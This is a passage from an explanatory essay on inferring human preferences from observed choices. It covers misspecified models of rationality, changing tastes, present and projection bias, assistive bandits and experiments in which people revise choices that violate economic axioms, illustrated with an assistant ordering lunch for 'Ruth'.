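With unlimited data, the analyst chooses θ̃ because it makes the observed behaviour more probable under the assumed model than θ* does. The gain in average log-probability is at most D, because a gain of D would make the fit perfect. The curvature makes the gain at least c/2 times the squared distance between θ̃ and θ*. The squared error is therefore at most 2D/c, so dividing the divergence by 100 divides the bound on the error by only 10.

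Even a small error can reverse the inferred ranking of two options. Suppose Ruth slightly prefers noodles and would choose soup 45% of the time if she always looked at the menu. But one time in five she taps the top item, soup, without looking, so she chooses soup 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 56% of the time. An analyst who assumes noisy rationality with β = 1 infers a utility gap of 0.24 in favour of soup, when the true gap is 0.20 in favour of noodles. The divergence is 0.024. If we allow gaps of up to 2.2 in either direction, c is 0.09 and the bound permits an error of up to 0.73. The actual error of 0.44 is well within the bound but still reverses the ranking.

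The assumption about curvature can also fail. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task in which increasing a reward first makes an action less attractive and then more attractive again, which the assumption rules out. But the bound held up in their simulations of people who were short-sighted, underestimated the role of chance, or were still learning the task.

They also collected data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game where the player must land a spacecraft on a pad. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed before reaching the pad. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players, used it as a stand-in for a real human, and tried to infer where the pad was. For their assumed model of the human, they used mixtures of this program and a near-optimal player. The more the mixture resembled the human players, the more accurately the researchers located the pad.

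This is an easy test, because every improved model was a step directly towards the truth. A researcher who replaces one wrong bias with another may not get any closer to it. A smaller divergence also lowers only the upper limit on the error, so the error itself could still grow.

More data doesn't solve the problem either. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) developed a method that decides in which environment to observe a person next. After n rounds of observation, the loss from acting on the inferred reward shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, assuming that the person is noisily rational with a known β. If only β is wrong, the inferred reward function is still correct apart from its scale. For more general departures from the model, the guarantee includes an extra error term proportional to how suboptimal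 the person is, and this term does not shrink with more observations.

### Mistakes about the menu

An analyst can also be wrong about which options the person was choosing from. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping caught their eye. The shopper never noticed the cheaper, larger packet beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer that they like flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

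The worst errors arise when the best option is on the assumed menu but not the real one, and the real menu includes something the analyst doesn't know about. Suppose the assistant thinks Ruth chose from soup, noodles and curry, but the soup and noodles had sold out and the only alternative to curry was liver. Ruth dislikes curry but hates liver, so she orders the curry. The assistant concludes that she likes curry better than soup or noodles, when the opposite is true.

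In simulations by Freedman and colleagues, this kind of error caused an average regret of 2.06. The average was 0.23 when the assumed menu included everything on the real one plus the best option, which the real one lacked. It was about zero when the menus only partly overlapped but both included the best option. A few cases of very high regret account for most of the difference, since the median was zero for every kind of error. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a larger menu when in doubt. In the example, adding liver would help because the assistant could then take the order partly as evidence against liver. Removing the dishes that had sold out would help more.

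### When the preference itself has changed

Most of these models assume that preferences stay fixed. If someone's taste does change, a model with a fixed utility function can only account for the new behaviour as noise or a bias. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) makes the related criticism that earlier research on human suboptimality, including the work of Evans and colleagues, assumes that a person's policy never changes.

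Suppose Ruth chooses soup 90% of the time for 70 lunches, then comes to prefer noodles and chooses them 90% of the time for the next 30. She has chosen soup at 66% of all lunches, so a noisily rational model with a fixed utility function would imply that she mildly prefers soup and chooses rather carelessly. But she has had a strong preference throughout, first for soup and now for noodles. The bound from Hong and colleagues does not cover this error, because it limits the distance from a single true θ*, and Ruth has had two.

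An analyst could let the utility function change over time, as in the models of switching mice, but would have to hold β and the biases fixed. If they can all change at once, the analyst can't tell from the data which of them did.

Attributing a changed preference to a bias can be worse than treating it as noise. Suppose someone walks past the doughnut shop to the café for months, then starts stopping for doughnuts because they have come to prefer them. A model with fixed preferences could explain the stops as temptation and the earlier walks as times they happened to avoid it. An assistant that mistook the change for noise would be slow to adapt, but one that mistook it for temptation might plan a route around the doughnut shop and so keep the person from something they now want.

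The walker's route could help correct this mistake. Someone who now prefers doughnuts would go straight to the nearest branch, while someone who gives in to temptation would keep setting off for the café. Ruth's lunch orders record only what she finally chose, so the assistant has no similar evidence.

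## Changing behaviour with stable preferences

On Thursday, Ruth asks the assistant to order her a salad for the following Tuesday. On Tuesday, she cancels it and has a pie. Her tastes may have changed since Thursday, but people also break plans, misjudge their future appetites and find out what they like without any change in their utility function.

### Plans that people don't keep

Economists often attribute a broken plan to present bias, the extra weight people give to immediate rewards. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, argues that this diagnosis relies on an assumption researchers usually leave unstated. He distinguishes three properties of choices between a smaller, earlier payment and a larger, later one.

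*Stationarity* means that, on a given day, a person's ranking of two payments does not change if both are delayed by the same amount. *Time invariance* means that the person would rank the payments the same way on any other day, as long as the wait for each payment is unchanged. *Time consistency* means that the ranking of two payments with fixed dates stays the same as those dates approach, so the person keeps to the plan.

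Three questions are enough to look for violations of all three properties. In each, x is the later payment at which the person becomes willing to wait.

| Asked in | Sooner payment | Later payment |
|---|---|---|
| Week 0 | $100 in week 0 | x₁ in week 1 |
| Week 0 | $100 in week 4 | x₂ in week 5 |
| Week 4 | $100 in week 4 | x₃ in week 5 |

Stationarity implies x₁ = x₂, time invariance implies x₁ = x₃, and time consistency implies x₂ = x₃. Any two of these equations imply the third, and the same holds for the properties. For example, under stationarity, someone's week 0 ranking of payments in weeks 4 and 5 matches their week 0 ranking of the same amounts in weeks 0 and 1. Under time invariance, that ranking matches their week 4 ranking of the amounts in weeks 4 and 5. They therefore keep to their plan, as time consistency requires.

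So anyone who breaks a plan must violate stationarity or time invariance. Someone with a constant present bias violates only stationarity. They ask for more to wait when the sooner payment is immediate, and the extra amount is the same every week, so x₂ < x₁ = x₃. If x₁ = x₂ but x₃ is different, the first session shows no sign of present bias, and something changed before the second session.

Halevy put these questions to first-year economics students in Vancouver. They already attended a weekly tutorial, so they didn't need an extra trip to collect a later payment. The later payment rose from $99 to $110 in $1 steps. A coin toss decided whether a student's week 0 or week 4 answers would count, and students couldn't see their old answers when they chose again.

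| Answers | Properties that hold | Students | Of these, more impatient in week 4 than planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = x₂ = x₃ | all three | 41 | none |
| x₁ = x₃ ≠ x₂ | time invariance only | 12 | 3 |
| x₁ = x₂ ≠ x₃ | stationarity only | 25 | 18 |
| x₂ = x₃ ≠ x₁ | time consistency only | 15 | none |
| all different | none | 24 | 16 |

Of the 117 students, 61 changed their answer about weeks 4 and 5, and 37 of those became more impatient. Only three of the 37 gave the answers that a constant present bias would produce, and 18 had shown no special preference for immediate money in week 0. An analyst who saw only the plan and the revision might still diagnose present bias in all 37. In a second experiment, 59 students did not know that they would choose again. Of the 22 who became more impatient, five gave answers that fitted a constant present bias.

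Some of these students may have answered carelessly, since a slip of one dollar moves a person from one row to another. When Halevy counted differences of up to a dollar as equal, 47 students still broke their plans, and again only three fitted a constant present bias. Students may also have made larger slips, and the experiment provides no error rate because nobody answered the same list twice in one session. But errors that average zero would not explain why the payment students wanted for waiting a week, starting on the day they were asked, rose from $103.68 in week 0 to $104.92 in week 4.

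Halevy suggests that some students had run out of cash. Twenty-five of the 117 refused every later payment when the $100 was immediate, in one session or the other, including 18 of the 37 who became more impatient. A student who can't pay the rent may want money now because their circumstances have changed, without having become a more impatient person. Distrust could explain some of the 15 students who were consistent but not stationary. Someone who doubts that the experimenter will come back takes $100 today, yet is willing to wait from week 4 to week 5, because an experimenter who turns up in week 4 will probably turn up a week later.

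On Thursday, the assistant should similarly ask Ruth what she wants for lunch that day and what she wants for Tuesday. If she takes the pie on Thursday but plans a salad for Tuesday, and does the same the following week, her behaviour fits a stable temptation. If she has a salad on Thursday and then wants pie on Tuesday, something else has happened in between. Her next plan is also informative, like the route of the walker who passed the doughnut shop, because she will stop ordering salad in advance if she has gone off it.

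### Surprises between the plan and the day

Even when people consistently revise their plans in one direction, the cause need not be present bias. In a 1998 experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, about half of the participants chose a healthy snack a week ahead, but only about 20% did when they were unexpectedly allowed to choose again on the day. Economists often cite this as an example of a preference reversal.

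Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, give an example of time-consistent people who would behave in this way. One day in five, they feel gorged, and the unhealthy snack is worth 5 less to them than the healthy one. On other days it is worth 1 more. If they don't know in advance how they will feel, the expected advantage of the unhealthy snack is

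0.2 × (−5) + 0.8 × 1 = −0.2

so all of them order the healthy snack, and 80% switch on the day. This is an even larger shift than Read and van Leeuwen found, although these people never regret their plans or change their utility function. They order the healthy snack as a precaution against a rare but very unpleasant outcome.

Strack and Taubinsky prove that such explanations are hard to exclude. Suppose the options lie along a line, such as hours of work, and each person likes options less the further they are from a favourite point. If the analyst knows the full ranking made in advance, the choices contradict time-consistent preferences only when some pair of options is ranked one way in advance and always the opposite way on the day. A shift from 50% to 20% is much weaker than such a reversal.

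Strack and Taubinsky also show how widely estimates can vary. In their example, a person plans to divide a task equally between two days, but on average does only 45% of it on the first. They fitted these figures exactly under 14 sets of assumptions about the cost of effort and what the person learns after planning. The present-bias factor b ranged from 0.15, an extreme present bias, to 8.17, an extreme bias towards the future. Researchers' usual assumptions gave 0.67 or 0.82.

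An analyst can do better by measuring how strongly people prefer one option in terms of something whose value stays the same between the plan and the day. Strack and Taubinsky (2026), in the published version of the paper, say that preferences can then be "priced out". Money paid in the distant future is one candidate. In the snack example, suppose one unit of utility is worth £1 of such money. A week ahead, people would give up 20p for the healthy snack. On the day, they would give up £5 for it if they feel gorged and £1 for the unhealthy snack otherwise, which again averages 20p in favour of the healthy one. If the week-ahead average across many people differs from the average on the day, surprises of the kind they expected cannot be the whole explanation. They may be time-inconsistent or may have forecast their own tastes badly.

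### Forecasting tomorrow's appetite

People with *projection bias* underestimate how much their preferences will change when their state changes. Köszegi and Rabin illustrate it with another small bet on one's own future choice, between an appetiser and a full main course at a later meal. People predict the main course if they are hungry when they bet and the appetiser if they are full. At the meal, they choose according to how hungry they are then, whatever they predicted, so they lose the bet whenever their hunger has changed in between.

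Their utility function u(c, s), which depends on the food c and the state of hunger s, is the same throughout. The mistake is in the forecast. In the extreme form, somebody who is in state s expects to have the utilities u(c, s) at the later meal, even if they know they will be in a different state s′. One simple way to represent milder cases is

predicted utility = (1 − a)·u(c, s′) + a·u(c, s)

where a runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for the extreme form. Suppose the main course is worth 4 more than the appetiser to Ruth when she is hungry and 2 less when she is full. Just after a large lunch, she orders for a day when she knows she will be hungry. The predicted advantage of the main course is 4(1 − a) − 2a = 4 − 6a, so she orders the appetiser if a is above two-thirds. When the meal arrives, she wishes she had ordered the main course.

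To detect projection bias, an observer needs to know how hungry people were when they planned. If Ruth's forecasts are accurate, her order for next Tuesday shouldn't depend on whether she has just eaten. A lack of self-control wouldn't explain such a dependence, as Köszegi and Rabin point out, because there seems to be no reason for today's hunger to affect which meal she would like to commit to. A permanent change of taste would affect her plans whether she made them before or after lunch. People who are hungry today may have larger appetites in general, so an experimenter should assign people at random to plan before or after a meal.

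Isolating projection bias requires comparing people who planned while hungry with people who planned while full, for the same future occasion. Read and van Leeuwen's overall figures don't show this comparison, because they average over all the experimental conditions. If many participants had planned while full, projection bias would also have shifted choices towards unhealthy snacks. The fall from 50% to 20% is therefore consistent with temptation, unpredictable appetites and projection bias.

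Köszegi and Rabin show that an observer can sometimes detect such a mistake without knowing anyone's state. Suppose each person in a large group bets on which option they will later choose, giving up a little money if they choose anything else. If those who bet on curry are no more likely to choose it than everyone else, their confidence was misplaced. Projection bias would explain this, since each of them would have mistaken a passing appetite for a lasting one.

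An assistant that has found the bias still has to estimate what Ruth likes. Köszegi and Rabin assume that people understand their current state, so hungry people know what food is worth to them at that moment. They then measure each preference in the state to which it applies, using a good whose value doesn't depend on hunger, such as retirement savings. If Ruth would give up £4 of savings for the larger meal when hungry and 50p when moderately full, the assistant can tell that the larger meal matters more to her when she is hungry, which her advance orders wouldn't reliably show.

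### Discovering what one likes

A person can also forecast badly because they have never tried the thing they are choosing. The economist Charles Plott built a general theory on this in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). According to his *discovered preference hypothesis*, people have coherent underlying preferences, but biases can keep them from acting on these preferences in unfamiliar situations. With enough experience and incentive, they come to make considered choices that reflect what they wanted all along.

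On this view, late choices are a better guide than early ones, as with the toddler who learned to take the cupcake, and reversals along the way are part of the search. This provides the normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem requires, but it may be wrong. Sugden (2024), in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, recounts Kahneman's objection that Plott assumes people have a latent rationality even when their behaviour doesn't show it. Kahneman compared this to a psychology of vision that takes accurate sight for granted and explains only illusions. People overestimate distances in fog because they use blur as a cue to distance, which helps them judge correctly in clear air. Studying the illusion reveals how accurate sight works, and Kahneman thought that errors in choice should be studied in the same way.

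The hypothesis also predicts that anomalies should fade with practice. Sugden reports that he, Cubitt, Loomes and Starmer often found that violations of expected utility theory persisted after people had repeated the tasks for real money, sometimes in markets. A defender of Plott could answer that the participants needed more practice, but unless the defender specifies how much is enough, no experiment could refute the hypothesis.

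Stable choices can also be mistaken. In *Preference Discovery*, Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig argue that people reverse their choices while learning what they like and eventually stabilise, though not necessarily at their true preferences. They suggest that people become increasingly pessimistic about goods they haven't tried, and that the loss from poor choices shrinks over time but need not reach zero. In their online experiment, people learned roughly as predicted but made even more errors than the theory implied. If Ruth's only bowl of noodles was bad, she might order soup for the next ten years even though she would prefer a typical bowl of noodles. Her choices would be consistent, so the assistant would have no reason to suspect a mistake.

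### Helping someone who is still learning

In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) study how an assistant could help in this situation. A *multi-armed bandit* is a row of slot machines with unknown average payouts, and the player has to find the best one by playing. In their version, the player asks for a machine and the assistant decides which one to play. The player sees the payout, but the assistant sees only the requests. In Ruth's case, the machines are dishes and the payouts are how much she enjoys them.

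If Ruth already knew what she liked and only made random slips, the assistant's task would be easy. It could serve whichever dish she had requested most often. Chan and colleagues prove that the total expected loss is then finite, however long this continues. For two dishes, it is at most

(difference in value) / (√f₁ − √f₂)²

where f₁ and f₂ are the shares of her requests that go to the better and the worse dish. With shares of 70% and 30%, the loss never exceeds about 12 times the difference in value between the two dishes.

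The same assistant can fail if Ruth is learning. Suppose she knows what soup is like and always requests the dish she has enjoyed most on average so far. After one bad bowl of noodles, she requests soup. Once soup is also her most frequent request, the assistant always serves it, so she learns nothing more about noodles and keeps requesting soup. Ruth could also get stuck without the assistant, but the assistant treats her repeated requests as confirmation that soup is the better dish.

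An assistant that allows for learning can prevent this. Chan and colleagues assume only that Ruth most often requests the dish with the best average so far. The assistant usually serves her most common request, but it also serves every dish from time to time, less and less often but without ever stopping. Her averages approach the true values, and the loss per lunch falls to zero. A real assistant would probably have to suggest a bowl of noodles instead of imposing one, and the proof doesn't cover suggestions that she can refuse.

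Some people who choose badly on their own are easy to assist. Suppose that each lunch is either good or bad, and that Ruth repeats her order after a good lunch and switches to another dish at random after a bad one. On her own, she will keep ordering worse dishes a fixed fraction of the time. But an assistant that knows her rule can infer from each order exactly how the last lunch went, so it can do as well as the best possible strategy that observes the outcomes directly. The assistant would be wrong to treat her switches as noise or changes of taste, because each one means that her last lunch was bad.

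### What a learner's choices reveal

Chan and colleagues help the learner without trying to recover the whole reward function. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi, Gould and Russell ask what an observer can infer just by watching. Both of their models of the learner have one true reward function, R*, and in both the learner sees the rewards while the observer sees the actions.

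A *no-regret learner* may start badly, but the average loss per choice, compared with always taking the best action, falls towards zero. If a₁, …, a_T are the learner's first T choices, then

max over a of Σ R*(a) − Σ R*(a_t) ≤ f(T)

where both sums run over the T choices and f(T) grows more slowly than T. To find the best action, the observer can predict at each step that the learner's previous choice is the best one. Because this prediction copies the learner with a delay of one step, it loses at most f(T) plus 1, with rewards between 0 and 1. So the observer's average loss also falls to zero.

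The observer may never learn the rest of the reward function. Suppose Ruth orders noodles at every lunch. She may enjoy noodles and get nothing from soup, with rewards of 1 and 0, or she may enjoy both equally, with rewards of ½ and ½. She is a no-regret learner in either case, and her orders are identical. The two reward functions are about 0.71 apart in Euclidean distance, so the observer's estimate will be off by at least 0.35 on average under one of them, no matter how many lunches it sees. An assistant could still order for Ruth while noodles are available, but it wouldn't know how disappointed she would be to get soup.

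The other learner follows noisy rationality using an estimate of the rewards, R̂_t, which improves over time:

P(a at time t) ∝ exp(β·R̂_t(a)), with Σ max over a of |R̂_t(a) − R*(a)| ≤ f(T)

where f(T) again grows more slowly than T. Because β stays fixed, this learner never stops choosing inferior options occasionally, and how often they do so is evidence about what those options are worth. The observer calculates the share of choices that each option has received so far and works out which rewards would produce these shares.

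Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this simple averaging works. If the learner's total error grows no faster than the square root of the number of choices, the observer's total error grows only slightly faster than that, so the average error shrinks towards zero. Early choices based on bad estimates eventually make up a negligible part of the record. The guarantee holds only once the learner has tried every option and only if the observer knows β, and it is weak for options the learner rarely picks. They also prove a similar result for settings where the available rewards depend on the current state, with less weight on states the learner seldom visits.

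The paper leaves two conjectures open, one for a single repeated choice and one for choices across several states. Under both, some method can predict the learner's eventual choice probabilities with a total error, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, that grows in proportion to β and to the square root of the number of choices. Such a method would also find the best action. A weaker version already follows from the averaging result, because nearly correct rewards imply nearly correct choice probabilities. The conjectured bounds would improve on this by removing the initial wait and the penalty for rarely chosen options.

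All of these guarantees assume that R* never changes, but one early change is mathematically indistinguishable from learning. Suppose Ruth really preferred soup for her first 20 lunches and has preferred noodles ever since. If we set R* to her later tastes and relabel her earlier tastes as a bad estimate R̂_t, she satisfies the definition of a noisily rational learner. The observer would correctly recover what she likes now but wrongly conclude that her first 20 lunches were mistakes. If her tastes keep changing, the guarantees fail because her choices never settle around a single R*. An analyst could then use models that allow rewards to switch, but those models would also treat learning as a switch.

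### Learning or a change of taste?

This example uses ten of Ruth's lunches. Soup had sold out in weeks 4 and 6, so she had to have noodles, but she could choose either dish in the other weeks. The table gives the value of each dish under two explanations of her behaviour. Under both, she always orders the available dish with the higher value.

| Week | Order | Learning: soup, expected noodles | Changed taste: soup, noodles |
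|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | soup | 6, 4 | 6, 5 |
| 4 | noodles (no soup left) | 6, 4 | 6, 5 |
| 5 | soup | 6, 5.5 | 6, 5 |
| 6 | noodles (no soup left) | 6, 5.5 | 6, 5 |
| 7–10 | noodles | 6, 6.3 or more | 4, 5 |

On the learning account, Ruth first guesses that noodles are worth 4, and gives that guess as much weight as one bowl. The bowl in week 4 is worth 7, which raises her estimate to (4 + 7)/2 = 5.5, still below soup. The bowl in week 6 is worth 8 and raises it to (4 + 7 + 8)/3 ≈ 6.3, so she changes to noodles. On the other account, she knows from the start what noodles are worth, and starts to like lentils less after week 6. Both accounts predict that she will order noodles in week 11, and more orders of noodles won't show which account is right.

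It would help to know how often she had eaten the noodles before week 1. If she had already eaten 50 bowls worth 4 on average, two good ones would raise her estimate only to about 4.1, and she would have gone back to soup in week 7. In that case, this kind of learning could not explain the change.

Otherwise, the assistant needs to know how much she enjoys each dish once she has eaten it. Suppose the noodles sell out in week 11 and she has soup again. If she switched because she learned that she likes noodles, she should rate the soup 6, as she would have in week 1. If she went off lentils, she should now rate it 4. The assistant can make this comparison only if it asked for a rating in the early weeks, and it has to assume that she still uses the scale in the same way. It should also record her ratings of the noodles, because a growing taste for noodles would leave her rating of the soup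 at 6, just as learning would. In that case, her ratings of the noodles would have risen since week 4.

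## Letting people reconsider their choices

The assistant could also show Ruth her two orders side by side and ask whether she wants to change either of them. Economists have run similar experiments, in which they look for conflicts among a person's choices, point them out and let the person revise. They count a choice the person changes as an error and one the person keeps as a preference. This relies on the normative assumption that people's choices better reflect what they want after they have seen the conflict.

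The conflict is usually between someone's choices and an *axiom*, a basic rule in a theory of rational choice. When people break an axiom, either they have made a mistake or economists have attributed the wrong kind of utility function to them. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, quote the statistician Leonard Savage, who reversed one of his own choices and wrote, "I have corrected an error." They designed an experiment to test whether other people also see their own violations as errors.

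### Six rules and their opposites

Nielsen and Rehbeck asked 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University, which of six rules they wanted to apply to their choices between gambles. They also offered the opposite of each rule.

| Rule | What it requires | Adopted the rule | Adopted its opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | Someone who picks A from A, B and C also picks A from A and B | 83% | 12% |
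| Dominance | If A always gives at least as good a chance of winning more than any given amount, pick A | 90% | 9% |
| Transitivity | Someone who picks A over B and B over C also picks A over C | 83% | 11% |
| Independence | Someone who picks A over B still does so when the same third gamble is mixed into both | 83% | 14% |
| Branch independence | If two gambles share a part, replacing that part in both does not change the choice | 82% | 15% |
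| Consistency | Someone who picks A over B does so every time | 85% | 5% |

The experimenters paid each participant for one randomly selected decision, which could be the decision about a rule. Suppose that rule was transitivity, and the participant then picked A over B and B over C. If they had adopted the rule, A was automatically chosen over C for them; otherwise, they chose between A and C themselves. Participants knew that prizes ranged from $0 to $30 but not which gambles a rule would apply to, so they had little reason to adopt a rule they expected to dislike.

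The opposite rules served as controls. Under the opposite of transitivity, for example, someone who prefers A to B and B to C ends up with C instead of A. A participant who adopted rules to please the experimenter, or to avoid making decisions, should have adopted these too. Participants adopted about 85% of the real rules but only 11% of the opposites.

Nielsen and Rehbeck then gave participants 33 choices adapted from experiments that provoke violations. Participants who had adopted a rule were no better at following it. They broke it at 30% of opportunities, compared with 24% for those who had not adopted it, and the difference was not statistically significant.

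In one problem, participants chose between a 40% chance of $6 and a 20% chance of $10. Another problem added a 20% chance of $7, which is plainly worse than the $10 gamble but makes that gamble look attractive by comparison. Participants who chose the $6 gamble from the pair and the $10 gamble from the larger menu broke the first rule. If they had adopted that rule, they later saw it and both choices on one screen, with a neutral explanation of what they would have chosen under the rule. They could change either choice, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was.

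| Rule | Violations | Changed gambles to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Dominance | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Branch independence | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Consistency | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| All six rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
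| All six opposites | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

(In the remaining cases, participants made some other change, usually one that still left a conflict.)

When participants either changed their gambles to fit a real rule or dropped the rule, they changed the gambles 79% of the time, compared with 36% for the opposite rules. Nielsen and Rehbeck therefore interpret many of the violations as mistakes, though they do not claim that violations of these axioms are mistakes in general. Some participants clearly valued the chance to reconsider, as 46% were willing to give up a dollar to have their revised choices count for at least one rule (reported in the online appendix).

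The consistency results fit well with Birnbaum's assumption that contradictory answers within one session are errors. Participants changed their answers to match in 41 of 52 cases and never dropped the consistency rule.

The results for dominance are much harder to square with the idea that people keep what they prefer. One problem offered these two gambles:

| | Highest prize | Middle prize | Lowest prize |
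|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | 85% chance of $9.75 | 5% chance of $9 | 10% chance of $1.25 |
| Gamble B | 90% chance of $9.75 | 5% chance of $1.50 | 5% chance of $1.25 |

Gamble B is better, because we can turn it into A just by lowering some of its prizes. But anyone who compares the gambles column by column will notice that $9 is much more than $1.50. Of the 59 participants who had adopted the dominance rule and still picked A, 20 switched to B, 11 dropped the rule and 27 kept both the rule and their choice. If keeping a choice revealed a preference, most of these people would have preferred less money. More likely, they still didn't see why B was better, or didn't want to spend time on it.

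### Revising without a rule, and revising after an argument

In Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball's procedure, as Nielsen and Rehbeck describe it, people answer questions about risky retirement investments in several formats. Under the axioms, the answers should agree across formats, so the researchers can show people where their answers differ, explain the inconsistency and let them reconsider over several rounds, without ever stating an axiom. For example, one format presents a simple gamble and another a compound gamble, whose prizes are themselves gambles. After seeing both formats together, people on average revised their answers towards what the independence axiom requires.

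Letting people reconsider their choices can correct estimates of risk aversion. Suppose someone puts 40% of their savings into shares when asked in one format and 60% when asked in another. An economist who used only the first format would estimate a higher risk aversion than one who used only the second. If the person settles on 60% after seeing both, the first estimate overstated their risk aversion, and collecting more data in that format would not have revealed the error.

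Humphrey and Kruse (2024, 2025) found people much less willing to revise their choices. They gave participants arguments about the specific choices they had just made, including some for Savage's version of the independence axiom, and then let them choose again. Participants often kept the choices that broke the axiom. Slovic and Tversky had reported the same in 1974, but with only 29 participants and no real money.

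One of Nielsen and Rehbeck's own problems shows why people might hold on to such choices. Participants chose between $10 for certain and an 80% chance of $13.50, and separately between a 25% chance of $10 and a 20% chance of $13.50. The second pair is the first with a 75% chance of winning nothing mixed into both options, so independence requires people who choose the $10 option in one pair to choose it in the other. But someone may like the certainty of the $10, which only the first pair offers. Of the 37 participants who had adopted the rule and broke it here, 11 changed their choices to follow it, four dropped the rule and 21 left the conflict unresolved. For this axiom, the findings of the two research programmes are closer than their conclusions suggest.

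### Which rules hold up

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reran Nielsen and Rehbeck's analysis and got the same figures. They then changed the statistics so that people who broke many rules would not dominate the results, and compared each rule with its own opposite. People revised their gambles to fit the real rule significantly more often than its opposite in only two cases, irrelevant alternatives and transitivity. (Branch independence joined them under the original statistical method.)

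Bayle and colleagues conclude there is no evidence that people see violations of the other four rules as mistakes. That conclusion is too strong for the consistency rule. Only 5% of participants adopted the opposite rule, which left seven violations to compare with, and almost no difference would be significant with so few. The researchers acknowledge this problem and call for a larger sample.

The case against independence is stronger. Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran an online experiment with 500 people that focused on this rule. Participants changed their gambles to fit independence in 31% of violations, and to fit its opposite in 31% as well. The control therefore failed for independence, although it had worked for the six rules together.

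But it isn't clear why people leave violations of independence uncorrected. Bayle and colleagues suggest both that people reject the axiom and that it is too complex for them to recognise when they have broken it. If people reject the axiom, the choice is a preference, but if they don't recognise the violation, it may be an error. In the laboratory, participants dropped the axiom in only 16% of violations and left the conflict unresolved in 47%. Someone who rejected the axiom would have had good reason to drop it, so the figures fit confusion or lack of interest at least as well as rejection.

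Bayle and colleagues also ran a new, preregistered online experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 participants. People who had adopted the rule and broken it changed their gambles to follow it in 21% of violations on average, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. The difference was highly significant but much smaller than in the laboratory, where the rates were 71% and 17%. And 51% of the online participants adopted the opposite rule, which suggests that many of them either didn't understand the rules or didn't read them carefully. The replication supports the claim that some people regard these violations as mistakes, but it doesn't show that most do.

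### An experiment in which most violations looked intentional

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Nielsen and Rehbeck. They classified a violation as a mistake if the person ended up both endorsing and following the rule, and as intentional if the person ended up doing neither. About 70% of the violations that fit one of these descriptions were intentional.

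Their main experiment had 237 participants in Bonn and tested four rules: dominance, transitivity, consistency and branch independence. They left out the opposite rules because an absurd alternative might make an ordinary rule look better than it is. They called the rules "choice assistants" and let people revise all their choices relating to a rule together, including those that didn't conflict with it. They also chose gambles where breaking the rules could help people avoid regret. In the following example, the columns are four possible states of the world, exactly one of which occurs.

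| | State 1 (18%) | State 2 (20%) | State 3 (42%) | State 4 (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second gamble | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both gambles have a 20% chance of €30, but the first has a 42% chance of €9 and the second only a 38% chance, so the first dominates. Yet if state 4 occurs, someone who took the first gamble gets nothing and knows they could have had €30. With the second gamble, the most they can miss out on is €21, so someone who hates large regrets could reasonably take it.

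In the main experiment, 52% of participants broke the dominance rule at least once. When Herweg and colleagues showed another 112 people only the prizes and odds of each gamble, without the states, nobody broke it. The states may have given people a reason to worry about regret, or made it harder to see which gamble had better odds. The result fits both explanations, because removing the states removed both the reason for regret and the source of confusion.

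Much of the difference between the two studies' results comes from whom they count. Nielsen and Rehbeck let people revise a choice that violated a rule only if they had adopted the rule beforehand, which excludes those most likely to reject it. Herweg and colleagues included everyone. When they reanalysed their data using only people who had adopted the rule beforehand, the share of violations that were intentional fell from 45% to 13% for dominance and from 91% to 63% for branch independence. For transitivity and consistency, it fell from about three-quarters to a little under half.

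Including everyone creates a different bias, though. A person who declines a rule may agree with it but prefer to make their own decisions, or expect to follow it without help. If such a person breaks the rule by accident and changes nothing on the revision screen, Herweg and colleagues classify the violation as intentional. If someone who adopted the rule does the same, Herweg and colleagues put the case in a third category and leave it out of the comparison. A violation counts as a mistake only if the person goes back and changes a gamble, so inaction can add to the intentional violations but never to the mistakes. Herweg and colleagues point out that people changed their minds about the rule in 29% of the intentional cases, so fatigue can't explain all of them. But in the other 71%, people could have ended up in this category by doing nothing.

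The two studies also use "consistency" for different rules. Nielsen and Rehbeck's rule is that people should answer the same question the same way each time. Herweg and colleagues' rule also requires people to treat two gambles alike if they have the same prizes and odds, even when the prizes fall in different states of the world. Regret gives people a reason to break the second rule but not the first, which may help explain why only 54% adopted the second.

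When Herweg and colleagues removed the states from the display, their consistency questions gave people exactly the same choice twice. Of the 112 people who saw this version, 27% contradicted themselves, and 71% of the cases that could be classed as intentional or mistaken still counted as intentional. It's hard to see what these people could have intended. They may have been nearly indifferent, so that neither answer seemed worth changing. This is a reason to doubt the 70% figure, but not to return to assuming that most violations are mistakes.

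### Misunderstanding the options and choosing badly among them

The dominance results suggest that people can fail to correct an error even after someone explains it. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) offer a way to think about such cases. They call a choice *improvable* if a planner who had the same information, knew what the person wanted and could calculate perfectly would choose differently. An improvable choice isn't always a mistake, because a mental shortcut may save enough effort to be worth taking even if it sometimes leads to a worse option.

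In their model, the best choice is the option x that solves

max u(F(· | x, I)), over all x in X

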